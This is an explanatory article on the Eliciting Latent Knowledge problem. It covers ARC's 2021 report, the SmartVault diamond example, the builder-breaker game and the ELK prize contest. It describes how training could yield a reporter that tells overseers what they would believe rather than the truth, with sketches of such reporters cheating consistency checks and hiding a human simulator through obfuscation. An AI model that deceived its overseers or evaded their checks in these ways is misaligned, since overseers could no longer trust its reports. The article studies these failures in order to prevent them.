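# Eliciting Latent Knowledge: From the 2021 Report to the Empirical Papers

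## What the 2021 report asked for

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows about the world, including facts that the people questioning it cannot check. It belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) named the problem and gave it its standard example. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, published the report in December 2021. ARC hoped to find a method that worked on paper before anyone tried it on a real system, and the report contains no experiments.

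"Latent" knowledge is what a network works out in the course of doing another task. An event page by Gerlach for a talk by Christiano gives the example of a video model, which may infer the positions and velocities of objects because it needs them to predict the next frame. Nobody trained the model to state a velocity, and it has no way to do so. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's post announcing the 2021 report, describes the core difficulty as learning a mapping from the AI's model of the world to a human's.

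### The diamond and the camera

The standard example is the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond and many sensors and actuators for stopping thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators, so an AI operates them.

This AI is built around a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions the vault might take, and forecasts what the camera will show afterwards. People rate forecasts, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. A search procedure then runs through many action sequences and executes the one whose predicted footage gets the best rating. People judge only the predicted footage, so the chosen plan may be far too complicated for them to understand.

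But the human raters judge each plan by its predicted video. If a plan swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or puts a false picture in front of the camera, the video looks as good as one in which the diamond stayed put, so the search doesn't favor the plan that actually protects the diamond.

The owner could add more sensors, such as cameras that watch each other, or send a person in to look. Christiano and colleagues think extra sensors are worth having, but they don't want to rely on them because a sophisticated enough plan may defeat all of them at once, including the human inspector, whose report the AI could write itself. An owner who keeps buying cameras to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI is also already in a bad position. They don't expect everyone to refrain from building systems of this kind, though, if they turn out to work very well.

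The report's alternative is to question the predictor. Suppose it correctly predicts that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft because the thief has tampered with the camera. Its computation must then take the tampering into account, or it could not have predicted the footage correctly. If people could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get the answer "no", they could reject the plan without learning how the theft worked.

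### Two reporters

The reporter, which answers questions, is a second output attached to the predictor, and it shares all of the predictor's work of figuring out what is going on. The obvious way to train it is on easy scenes. A weak AI runs the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens and answer questions about it. The hope is that a reporter trained on their answers will continue to answer honestly when the scenes get harder. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats this as plausible at first sight, but raises a worry by working through a case in which the predictor's internals are simple enough to reason about.

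In that case the predictor uses a Bayes net, a graph of variables whose arrows show which variables depend on which. Each variable has a probability distribution given the ones that point to it. A variable may be as broad as whether the diamond is in the room or as fine as the voltage on a wire. The predictor fixes the variables it has been given (the first part of the video and the actions), infers probabilities for the rest, and uses them to predict the second part of the video. The people who label the training scenes also have a Bayes net, but with different variables. They watch the whole video, look at the actions, infer what probably happened, and answer each question using the relevant variables in their own net.

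Two quite different reporters could come out of training on their answers.

The direct translator takes what the predictor has inferred and converts it into the human's terms. For example, the predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human has one variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault" and "out of the country". The translator goes through the points, finds the diamond, and sets the human's variable to match. If *z* is everything the predictor has inferred and *h* is the human's variables, the translator computes *h* = *T*(*z*) for some translation *T* and answers questions from *h*.

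The human simulator ignores almost all of *z*. It takes only the first part of the video, the actions and the predicted second part, computes *P*(*h* | video, actions) using the human's own Bayes net, and answers from that. It therefore reports what a person would believe after watching the video, whereas the other reporter gives the belief a person ought to have about the room.

Christiano and colleagues admit they have no precise way to specify *T*, or even a general argument that it must exist. They rely on examples where it is obvious what *T* should be. But *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on training language models under oversight of varying quality, still uses both names with nearly their original meanings.

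A small invented example shows why training has trouble here. People judge 100 training clips correctly, but in 10 later clips a thief removes the diamond in a way no viewer could detect. The middle column covers a variant in which people mislabel 2 of the 100 training clips.

| Reporter | Agreement with labels, 100 clips labelled correctly | Agreement with labels, 2 of the 100 mislabelled | True answers, 10 undetectable thefts |
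|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 100 | 98 | 10 |
| Human simulator | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how much a reporter's answers disagree with the labels. The human simulator and the direct translator have the same loss when the labels are perfect, so the loss doesn't distinguish them. If the labels contain human mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss, even though it is the wrong reporter, because it reproduces those mistakes and the direct translator doesn't.

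The last column also understates the danger, because those ten clips are not a random sample of what the vault will do. If the search uses a human simulator to screen its plans, plans that fool people can again score well, and the search may favor plans that allow thefts of exactly this kind.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" mostly sets labelling errors aside. It describes several promising ways to reduce them, such as counting an answer as wrong only when a person is confident that an alternative is better, or training an AI critic to point out how the person might be mistaken. It also predicts that any method that favours the direct translator on perfect labels would still work with a few wrong ones. For example, if 10,000 examples were enough to train the direct translator, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would do no harm. The report treats the tie in the first column as a more serious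 problem, because more careful labelling can't remove it. Most of the report looks for other ways to break the tie, such as richer data or a penalty on how the reporter does its computing.

### What a solution has to do

An appendix to the report states the goal without vaults or diamonds. It starts from an "unaligned benchmark": an architecture *M* with adjustable parameters, a loss function for it, and an optimisation algorithm that finds parameters with low loss. This could be a video model or an agent trained by reward. To solve ELK for that benchmark, someone must supply a modified architecture *M*⁺ that can also answer a question in natural language after producing its usual outputs, and a training procedure for it, such that:

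1. training *M*⁺ takes a similar amount of computation to training *M*;
2. *M*⁺ runs in similar time;
3. when nobody asks it a question, *M*⁺ has a similar loss;
4. when someone asks it a question *Q*, it never gives an answer *A* that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than some other answer *A*′.

Conditions 1 to 3 are there because developers compete, and somebody would deploy the dishonest version if honesty required a great deal of computing or skill. They also close a loophole in condition 4, which does not require *M*⁺ to be right. A model with no information about where the diamond is can give a wrong answer and still pass, so a developer might try to meet the condition by training a less informed model. The requirement of similar loss makes that hard.

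All the weight then falls on "knows", and Christiano and colleagues do not define it. They offer seven informal signs. When a model answers *A* and every sign is present, they take that as compelling evidence that it knew *A*′ was better:

1. The question is plainly about something in the real world, call it *Z*, and it was equally plain in the relevant training examples.
2. *A* and *A*′ are very different answers, compared with any uncertainty or vagueness about *Z*.
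3. *Z* has observable effects, and the human roughly understands them.
4. The AI understands everything relevant about how the human uses words, and would answer correctly in cases the human could judge, if that lowered its loss.
5. *Z* matters to the original task: had *Z* been otherwise, different outputs would have been best.
6. Some feature of the AI's computation reliably tracks *Z*, and the AI achieves a lower loss because it does.
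7. On the input in question, the AI's outputs do much better in the real world, where *A*′ is right, than they would if *A* were right, and that same feature is the reason.

The fake diamond example fits this list well. The predictor forecasts a diamond on screen after the real one has been replaced with a fake, and it gets the footage right only because it has represented the swap. If its reporter then answers that the diamond is safe, that answer is hard to describe as an honest mistake.

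These signs are a checklist for judging imagined cases, where the storyteller decides what happens inside the network. The authors say they do not know how to test them in an arbitrary situation. Signs 6 and 7 look especially hard to check in a real network because they concern what causes the model's success, and an experimenter would have to find a substitute for them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), which gives the problem a formal definition, notes that the 2021 report calls the knowledge "latent" without specifying from whom it is hidden, and takes it to be hidden from the person asking.

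### Narrow questions only

The report covers only "narrow" elicitation. The person asking must already understand the question, and the right answer must be unambiguous to anyone who understood what was happening. The AI does not have to teach people new concepts or settle borderline cases.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" seeks a way to learn why things look the way they do. Suppose the cameras show people living normal, healthy lives. The people may be fine, or the camera may be pointed at a moving picture, at automata, or at actors trained to look happy. Each of the bad explanations requires somebody to have done extra work to make the scene look ordinary. A narrow reporter has to tell the ordinary explanation from all the others, but it does not have to describe what happened instead.

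One example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is a chair that looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05. An AI might represent the world as constantly changing physical fields, with no concept of a chair. If nothing happened to the chair, the AI should still answer that it is the same one. If somebody swapped the chair for a lookalike, however exotic the method, the answer "nothing has happened to it" is false.

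Under this restriction, some alarming facts can go unreported. If tiny machines in Bob's brain caused him to say "7" when Alice asked for a random number, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* would accept "randomness" as the explanation, because people have no better account of how Bob picks numbers. But if a machine had replaced the part of his brain that remembers the capital of France, the report would not accept "he learned it in school" as the reason he answers "Paris". Narrow elicitation also doesn't cover subtle manipulation that changes someone's values years later without any visible sign, and the report has only a tentative plan for handling that separately.

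Christiano and colleagues argue that the narrow version might be enough because AI systems that keep people safe also give them time, and people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their wiser future selves. They also argue that in a future that is going well, it should be clear whether humans are alive and healthy. They claim only "a good chance" that the narrow version suffices, which seems about right given how rough their scheme for deferring to future selves still is.

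### One bad case is enough

ARC's researchers judge a training strategy by its worst case. If they can describe one plausible situation in which the strategy produces a dishonest reporter, they reject the strategy and look for another. The situation can be unlikely as long as it is free of contradiction and physically possible, so a predictor that runs on a Bayes net counts. The researchers don't expect real networks to be so tidy, but they think real ones will probably do something similar some of the time, among much else, and that it would be odd for a method to work on the messy network and fail on the tidy one.

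Requiring a method to work whatever the network learns is unusual in machine learning, where people normally ask how often a method works. The main reason for the requirement is that a method that relies on people being able to outsmart the AI could stop working soon after AI systems reach human level, perhaps with little warning. If progress were fast, there would be no time to devise a replacement. A method that met the requirement would not have that problem.

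The other reasons are practical. Researchers can examine many strategies on paper in the time it takes to build and test one, and an ambitious target rules out most of them quickly. Working on paper also let ARC study problems that the 2021 report called "hard to test empirically with modern ML because models are too weak". The authors feared that such tests might become easy only shortly before the world needed the answers.

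ARC also knew people who thought the worst-case standard unnecessary. Some optimists expected training on easy questions to generalise honestly in practice, so that the bad case would never arise. Others expected it to arise only in superintelligent systems, by which time weaker and safer AI could help. Both views are defensible, and a Bayes net counterexample doesn't refute them, because it shows only that the bad case could happen. ARC answered that a worst-case solution would remove the need to rely on such hopes, and that even a failed search for one would show experimenters what to watch for. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

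### Reading a network from the inside

The empirical papers on this problem mostly look for a model's knowledge in its activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" discusses the simplest version of this idea, in which one unit in the network stands for whether the diamond is in the room. People could then read that unit and skip the reporter, but they would still have to make sure it did not stand for whether a human thinks the diamond is there.

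The usual tool is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare to a thermometer. A researcher records the activations *h* at some layer for many inputs, along with the correct label for each, and fits a set of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the weighted sum *w*·*h* + *b* is high for one label and low for the other. Fitting the probe does not change the network. A good fit means that the activations contain the information in a form a very simple classifier can use.

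Finding a property in a network's activations with a probe does not mean that the network uses it. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) treats this as a main limitation of the method, because the probe finds a correlation between activations and a property that may play no part in the network's output. Some information is also present before any learning. When Alain and Bengio probed an untrained network on images of handwritten digits, its random layers alone reduced the error from 8% to 2%. So a successful probe is not enough to meet sign 6 above, which requires a feature that causes the model to do well.

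Many of these papers score their probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) proves that this area is the probability that a randomly drawn positive example gets a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one. If a probe gives three true statements scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.5 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is what guessing gives. Howard (2026) explains in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* that a classifier below 0.5 ranks examples in reverse, and can still be a good one once its ranking is flipped.

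AUROC depends heavily on which examples are used to compute it. Suppose we add ten clips to the ten invented ones with undetectable thefts, and that the new clips look the same to a viewer but the diamond stayed. If each reporter scores how likely the diamond is to be there, the direct translator gets an AUROC of 1 on these twenty clips and the human simulator gets 0.5. Both get 1 on the hundred training clips, where people could see what happened.

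## The strategies the report tried and how each one failed

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on every scene that people can judge, so training on those scenes could produce either one. Christiano and colleagues spend most of their report trying to change the training so that it favours the direct translator. They present each attempt as a round in a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who tries to show how it could fail.

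### The rules

The builder proposes a strategy. The breaker replies with a test case that specifies how the predictor and the people who label the data reason. The builder says what a good reporter would do in that case, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder can object that the scenario is implausible, usually by asking for details until an inconsistency appears. If the objection holds, the breaker needs a new scenario; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy.

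The breaker has to show that the model gives a plainly wrong answer even though its latent knowledge includes the right one. The breaker can't win with a silly reporter, such as one that answers correctly until the year is 2022 and then says "banana", because the usual techniques for keeping models simple would probably eliminate it.

Both players start out vague. The breaker tries to defeat a whole family of strategies at once, and the builder adds detail only if the breaker gets stuck. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a mathematician who leaves a proof informal because she expects she could formalise it if asked.

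In a comment under *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021), an earlier account of the same approach, Christiano writes that he treats a failure story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. One of his own stories turned out to be implausible. In it, an AI predicts its data by simulating the world in terms of atoms and reading the predictions off the simulated computer that stores them. But the AI's own computer is part of that world, and it can't run a detailed simulation of itself. Christiano then changed the story so that the AI's model was merely lower-level than human concepts, or alien but simpler, and the original difficulty applied again.

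### Better labels

The builder could look for labels that are correct even where an ordinary viewer would be fooled. For example, a trusted person could operate the vault, try to trick the people watching, and then label the scene. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. A viewer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of any of them, and concludes that nobody touched the camera. A reporter that imitates the viewer disagrees with the operator's label, so training penalises it.

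The breaker responds with a more diligent simulator, a reporter that does the best inference it can in the human Bayes net. It misses the operator's trick only when the predictor misses it too, and then the direct translator also gets the answer wrong, so no training example favours the direct translator any more. The strategy fails later, when a more capable AI corrupts the camera's memory using some property of transistors that appears nowhere in the human Bayes net, and the diligent simulator reports that all is well.

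If the gap lies in what people understand, the builder can try to close it by having AI assistants teach them. The report uses "doing science" to mean any ordinary way people improve their understanding of the world, from reading books to running experiments. The assistants would be trained by methods such as debate or iterated amplification, which break a hard task into pieces small enough for a person to check. These methods have problems, but Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that they all work. The operator can then tamper with the vault in ways that depend on newly learned facts, and even perfect inference in the old human Bayes net would give wrong answers about the resulting scenes.

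But the predictor learned through gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to lower its loss, and this may take far fewer resources than learning through science. For example, training a stronger AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes into which proteins fold, might take far fewer resources than training a model that can explain why a given protein folds as it does. A solution to ELK isn't allowed to need many more resources than the system it replaces, so the assistants may reach that limit before people have caught up with the predictor. A reporter that uses the best understanding people can reach within the limit will then pass every test they can set, but miss tampering that depends on what only the predictor knows. The report calls this argument only superficially plausible, and allows that a builder might show that groups of people doing science can learn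 anything gradient descent can.

The last of these strategies, imitative generalization, uses the efficiency of gradient descent to improve people's own model of the world. It searches through possible changes to the human Bayes net, estimates how well people would predict the videos if they adopted each one, penalizes changes that people find improbable, and keeps the best. People then use the improved net to operate the vault and label scenes. This would deal with the previous counterexample if the search found the best net available for the resources spent, because the simulator would have no better human net to use.

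However, nothing forces the search to leave the "diamond" and "robber" variables alone when it adds facts about transistors, as the builder hopes it will. The best net might drop those variables, or keep them but change what they stand for, which is worse if nobody notices. People would then have a net that predicts pixels very well but no clear way to use it to tell whether the diamond is in the room.

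### Ontology identification

Christiano and colleagues call the remaining problem ontology identification. Given a model that makes good predictions in unfamiliar terms, the task is to find which parts of it correspond to the things people care about. To explain why they don't consider this hopeless, they imagine aliens who are simulating our universe and give us the code, along with a program that renders it as video. Working out the rules of the simulation unaided might take us tens of thousands of years. With the code, we might need only a few years to find the part that corresponds to a person walking about, and the match might be obvious once we found it.

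The report calls for a description of how people would recognise a correct match, for any Bayes net they might receive, rather than just the hope that they would. Without that description, people are back to searching for a reporter whose answers look right, and the search may return a human simulator.

The mismatch could take several forms. The easiest to picture is an AI that thinks in atoms while people think in solid objects, but the authors doubt this will happen. An AI might also predict society from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes or wants. The authors worry most about messy differences that people would struggle to describe. They give large language models as a possible example, since researchers can recognise some of what happens inside them but much of it remains obscure.

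According to the report, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another alignment organisation, was interested in the problem long before ARC. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, the earliest account ARC knows of, suggests matching states that behave alike in the two models. ARC objects that if thieves have doctored the sensors so that an empty room looks like a safe diamond, the match that best reproduces how people expect events to unfold pairs the empty room with "safe". ARC also asks for less than earlier writers, who often wanted a translation good enough to evaluate quite unfamiliar states of the world.

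Even a full solution to ontology identification might leave most of ELK unsolved. A network could run its own learning or planning process internally, and that process could have latent knowledge too. Christiano and colleagues say they don't know whether ontology identification accounts for 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

### Penalties on the reporter

Better labels had not separated the two reporters, so the builder turns to how each one computes its answers. The builder adds a regularizer, an extra term in the loss that penalises some property of the model. The report assumes perfect labels here, so both reporters do equally well on the questions, and training favors the one with the lower penalty.

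The builder penalises complexity, expecting the direct translator to be simpler than the human simulator. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people see the world, while the direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. The breaker responds with a bigger predictor, which might model the world as molecules, atoms or fields instead of solid objects. The definitions can then become longer while the human model stays the same size, so the penalty can end up favouring the human simulator.

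An appendix works this out for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The imagined people in this world see only how many cells are on in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. They think in terms of objects, such as one that stays still or one that moves diagonally. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells in each object, and the length of that description grows in proportion to the object's size. The human simulator stores only how the objects behave, which takes a description that grows more slowly, so it is simpler when the objects are large enough. The appendix argues that the human simulator is also faster, but only by assuming that people's observations become coarser as the objects grow.

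**Computation time.** The human simulator must work through the entire human Bayes net to answer a single question. The direct translator can look the answer up, so a penalty on computation time might favour it. A predictor with 10¹³ variables might also defeat this penalty, because looking anything up in it could be slow, but the direct translator can reuse the inference the predictor has already done. This saving might grow with the predictor, so making the predictor bigger doesn't show whether the penalty would work.

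The breaker therefore argues that the training scenes may not be hard enough for it to matter that the direct translator needs less computation. Practically impossible problems, such as reading an encrypted message without the key, wouldn't help, because the direct translator can't solve them either. For the penalty to work, the training data would need questions that are hard for the simulator but easy for a reporter that can read the predictor. Christiano and colleagues say that this counterexample "offers much more hope" than the earlier ones, and they can't rule out a clever dataset of that kind. They also think the hardest part of the problem might be over if the best-scoring reporter merely used direct translation as one of its internal steps, even if the reporter itself weren't honest.

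**Reading late variables.** The human simulator depends on the predicted video, which is the last thing the predictor computes. A reporter that reads the diamond's location could use much earlier results. The builder therefore penalizes each reporter for its own computation and for all the computation the predictor needed to produce what the reporter reads. Suppose a robber steals the diamond and puts up a fake screen that rips some time later. The direct translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The human simulator also needs the predictor to compute the rip, because the rip affects what a viewer will end up believing.

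The breaker needs a case in which the predictor works out what people will believe before it works out what is true. Suppose a very competent robber first rigs the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and will go through with the theft only if nobody can detect it. Once the camera is rigged, the predictor has worked out that people will believe the diamond is there, but not whether it will be. Now consider a reporter that stops as soon as it finds either that the diamond will be there or that people will believe it is. It can answer sooner than an honest reporter, and it answers that the diamond is safe. If this shortcut ever saves time during training, the reporter may learn it.

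**Working with many predictors.** A translator is specific to one predictor. It might check for a diamond by testing whether variable 38 equals variable 187, and if someone rearranged the predictor, its answers would turn to gibberish. The human simulator reads only the actions and the video, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way. The builder therefore adds a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works with. The penalty has a rationale besides trying to catch the simulator. Anyone who knows the human model and the translation also knows a good deal about the predictor, so the translator's parameters can partly describe it.

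A bad reporter can dodge this penalty by memorising what its predictor looks like. It spot-checks the predictor before each question, gives nonsense answers if anything has changed, and otherwise simulates a human. Memorising a complicated predictor would take many parameters, which the complexity penalty would discourage. But a model of physics can have a huge number of variables that all obey the same few laws, which makes it easy to memorise despite its size. The report doesn't treat this counterexample as completely settled, because a real predictor also has to know how the world starts out, including the people in it, and that information isn't simple.

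### Inconsistent answers

All the penalties so far treat each scene separately. The builder's last proposal is to compare a reporter's answers across many scenes and penalise patterns that don't make sense together. For instance, two scenes might differ only in whether a person can see the tampering. If the reporter mentions tampering only when it is visible, it may be reporting what people can see.

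In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping a robber and a 1% chance of doctoring the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened, so the diamond looks safe about 2% of the time. Suppose *X* is a harmless-looking feature of the vault's actions, such as repeatedly reading one memory location, that helps corrupt the camera. When *X* occurs, the predictor correctly puts the chance of tampering at 49%. People can notice *X* but don't see why it matters, so they still put the chance at 1%.

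When *X* occurs, the diamond looks safe about half the time. The human simulator takes this probability from the predictor and explains it in human terms. People consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely, so the simulator gives each a probability of about 25%. It almost never reports both together, because either one is enough to explain why the diamond looks safe.

| When *X* occurs | Tampering | Diamond defended | Both together | Both, if they were independent |
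|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | about 0.5% | about 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | 0.5% at most | about 6% |

In the simulator's answers, tampering and defence occur together far less often than chance would predict. This negative correlation comes from explaining one model's predictions with another model's beliefs, so penalising it would favour the direct translator. In other cases the telltale correlation is positive, depending on whether people overestimate or underestimate how often the diamond will look safe.

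Another attraction of the approach is that a simulator that processes one scene at a time has no information about which other scenes the checker will compare it with, and the number of possible combinations is astronomical. The report mentions a parallel in computer science, where a single prover can work out the most convincing thing to tell a sceptical checker, but two provers who can't communicate must give consistent answers, which is vastly harder. Answering honestly might be the easiest way to stay consistent.

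The breaker replies that a bad reporter can play the report's "look consistent game", giving whatever answers will pass the checks people can apply. This is a counterexample only if such cheating is possible and takes little enough computation to beat direct translation.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* conjectures that a way of cheating always exists. Otherwise, consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth, and the report suggests it isn't. People often face several consistent stories and choose between them on other grounds, such as which is simplest or which sort of model has worked before.

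The report sketches how a reporter would cheat the check in the table. The reporter starts with the human simulator's answers. It looks for a feature *X* of the current scene and two facts *Y* and *Z*, such as tampering and a successful defence, that a human simulator would wrongly treat as correlated whenever *X* holds. It then shifts its answers about *Y* and *Z* to counteract that correlation, without changing what it predicts for the camera. It repeats this for enough triples to lower its penalty.

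Most of this work involves only the human model, so the computation required doesn't grow with the predictor. The harder step is determining in which direction people are wrong about scenes with *X*. The obvious way is to run the huge predictor several times, but the breaker avoids this by using a model of intermediate size. If the human model has size *N* and the predictor has size 10¹² × *N*, a model of size 2*N* might already be good enough to detect the human mistakes, and the reporter could run it many times with little computation. The direct translator still has to deal with the full predictor.

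The cheating reporter might even score better than an honest one. People have some false beliefs about the world, so an honest reporter will sometimes fail their checks, while the cheating one can adjust its answers until they pass. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" claims to have "very little idea" whether this ruins the whole approach.

They also describe their argument as "very far from watertight" and think it quite possible that some consistency check would give direct translation a large advantage. That seems fair, since the cheat is a sketch and they say they would need to write out both the checks and the cheating algorithm to confirm that it works. But their more general point, that consistent answers can come from something other than the truth, doesn't depend on the sketch. It matters for later methods such as contrast-consistent search, which looks for a model's knowledge without labels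 by requiring consistent answers to a statement and its negation.

### What the authors would do anyway

All of the strategies failed, but Christiano and colleagues still saw ways forward. Several of the penalties seemed nearly good enough to force a bad reporter to do direct translation somewhere inside itself, and they hoped to extract that part using imitative generalization. They were most excited about asking *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. The direct translator's answers are consistent because the predictor's own variables are, whereas the human simulator searches for a consistent story. They acknowledged that they couldn't yet say what a "reason" is or exactly how they would use one.

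An appendix to the report considers what to do if a powerful AI arrived with far too little warning. The proposal is to train many reporters with different penalties and different data, and to treat a plan as suspect if *any* reporter mentions tampering. A reporter that does well in training and fails later has most likely failed by saying what a human would say, so an alarming answer should be taken seriously even if only one reporter gives it. This argument no longer holds if anyone trains the reporters to be alarming, or to disagree for the sake of variety.

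They would try at least the penalty on late variables, and a combined penalty based on complexity, computation time and whether the reporter works with many predictors. They would add the strongest consistency checks they could devise, and scenes that are hard for a bad reporter but easy for anyone who knows what happened. They had no recipe for producing either and would rely on highly skilled labellers. Some of the data would come from different people who make different mistakes, and a small part would be labelled extremely carefully. Where possible, they would also keep some of the data hidden from the predictor, so that it couldn't infer with certainty what the human evaluators were capable of.

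The 2021 report says these strategies could plausibly work for ontology identification in practice, but would almost certainly break down for models large enough to run their own internal learning or planning.

### How much a counterexample proves

A successful counterexample shows that a strategy isn't guaranteed to work. In most of these rounds, it shows only that a bad reporter would score at least as well as the direct translator in the imagined case, not that the strategy would fail there. The report says it isn't obvious which of the two reporters gradient descent would find.

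The scenarios also make different demands on the predictor. It must be large to defeat the complexity penalty, and easy to describe to defeat the penalty on working with many predictors. The report uses low-level physics because it meets both demands. But the report also says in a footnote that a mismatch of that kind doesn't seem very likely, and that suitable penalties would probably pick out the right translation fairly easily if it did occur. Physics is meant as a simple stand-in for messier mismatches. That may be reasonable, but it leaves open whether a messy predictor would also be easy to describe, as the counterexample requires.

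In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris distinguishes between two situations. If a misaligned AI is looking for ways past its overseers, one gap is enough, because the AI will search for it. A training process is not an adversary, so if it could produce a dangerous model, what matters is how common such models are among those it might produce. The SmartVault involves both situations. The search over plans selects for plans that fool the reporter, so even one exploitable blind spot is a serious problem. But no adversary chooses the reporter, so the possibility of a bad reporter is little evidence of how likely training is to produce one.

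ARC has a different reason for assuming the worst, and *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* gives a good defence of it. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, even though usually nobody does, because a scheme that survives this assumption will also work in easier conditions. But a scheme that fails in the worst case may still be adequate in easier conditions, so a penalty that fails on an imagined Bayes net may be adequate for the networks people actually train.

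In *My research methodology*, Christiano answers the complaint that real networks look nothing like his examples by saying he knows of no alignment scheme that works *because* a model is complicated. A messy model is more likely to have some part that is easy to understand, but less likely to be easy to understand throughout. This is a good reason to distrust a method that fails on simple cases, but it doesn't show how often the method would fail on real ones.

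Christiano also conceded a weakness in the game. A theorist who claims that an algorithm runs slowly on some graph can specify the whole graph, but nobody can specify a story about the world completely, so players have to rely more on judgement about what counts as a hard case. They also can't learn on paper how often training produces a human simulator. Christiano wanted experiments to go on alongside the theory, and he put the chance at perhaps 50% that no big theoretical insights were coming and that empirical work was all that mattered.

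## How the report spread: a shared document, prizes, explainers and critics

The Alignment Research Center published the report as a Google document of about 250,000 characters, roughly the length of a short book. It invited comments on two web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and offered to answer even basic or confused questions there through December. Christiano and colleagues published the forum post linking to the document on 14 December 2021, and it drew about 90 comments.

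A few people had seen the text before then. Holden Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board, reviewed a draft and asked why some very simple steps wouldn't solve the problem. Christiano and colleagues had expected readers to work that out themselves, and they changed the text to explain it. They thank Karnofsky, Buck Shlegeris, Jon Uesato and Carl Shulman for discussions and comments, but don't say who else read a draft. It is also unclear whether ordinary readers could comment in the Google document.

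### The contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced, in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for new moves in the builder-breaker game. Contestants had until 15 February to copy a template, write up a training strategy, and share the file with ARC.

A proposal could win without solving ELK if it survived every counterexample ARC had already described, so that defeating it would require a new one. This was still demanding, because ARC listed the features of its earlier counterexamples and asked for a strategy that worked when all of them held at once. One feature was that the AI could disconnect the camera and actuators from the world and replace them with a convincing simulation, so that nothing anyone did later would reveal the theft. Contestants could instead argue that some of these features were impossible or contradicted each other.

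ARC also told contestants that better data alone probably wouldn't be enough. It was most interested in penalties that depend on a model's internal structure, and it said it would hold purely behavioural proposals to a higher standard.

ARC ran the contest partly to find staff. It said the contest was meant to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, and it was willing to pay for ideas it had already had. Karnofsky told potential entrants that the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire. ARC then consisted of Christiano and Xu, and it worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed.

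The first round covered proposals received before 14 January. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 proposals from 25 people and $70,000 in prizes, including $20,000 for Sam Marks. Karnofsky would have won $15,000, but board members were ineligible.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals in all. According to its *ELK prize results*, it gave 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. The honourable mentions were $1,000 each, so the average prize was about $7,800. No prize was larger than $20,000, although ARC had offered $50,000 for a sufficiently promising idea that it had not already considered.

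### Random answers and scrambled simulators

Several contestants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because only the direct translator's answers can differ between two scenes that look identical. They proposed measuring this variation by how hard the answers are to predict or how much they change when the predictor's internal state *z* changes.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) answered with a reporter that estimates how likely a human viewer would consider each explanation of the footage, then picks one at random according to those probabilities, using *z* as the random seed. Suppose viewers would put the chance of hidden tampering at 1% whenever the footage looks normal. The reporter would then report tampering in about one such scene in a hundred, whether or not tampering had happened. In the training scenes, people are confident about what happened, so only one explanation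 is likely and the reporter's answers match the labels. If simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating, this reporter is also much simpler and faster than one that translates. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best of these proposals got honourable mentions.

Other contestants proposed checking whether the reporter contained a human simulator. If it did, a second AI that could read the reporter's activations should easily predict human behaviour, such as the guesses people make when unsure. Training would penalise the reporter if the second AI predicted well.

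ARC's counterexample to these proposals is an obfuscated human simulator, which gives the same answers as an ordinary one but has internals too scrambled to be useful for any other task. Many cryptographers think a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that other people can run it but can't adapt it to anything else, and ARC thought weaker scrambling would be enough to defeat these proposals. If translation is much more complex than simulation, the scrambled simulator is still simpler than the translator.

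The penalty pushes training towards a suitably scrambled program, because scrambling lowers the penalty, although such a program seems hard for gradient descent to find. The contest rules had stated that the breaker would often assume "you get what you train for", meaning that the model does whatever minimises its loss.

### Proposals that won prizes

The largest group of winners proposed rewarding the reporter when a second model could use its answers for a task, most often guessing the predictor's activations. Random answers vary a lot but carry little information that is easy to use, and limiting the second model's computing power should make it hard to extract anything from them.

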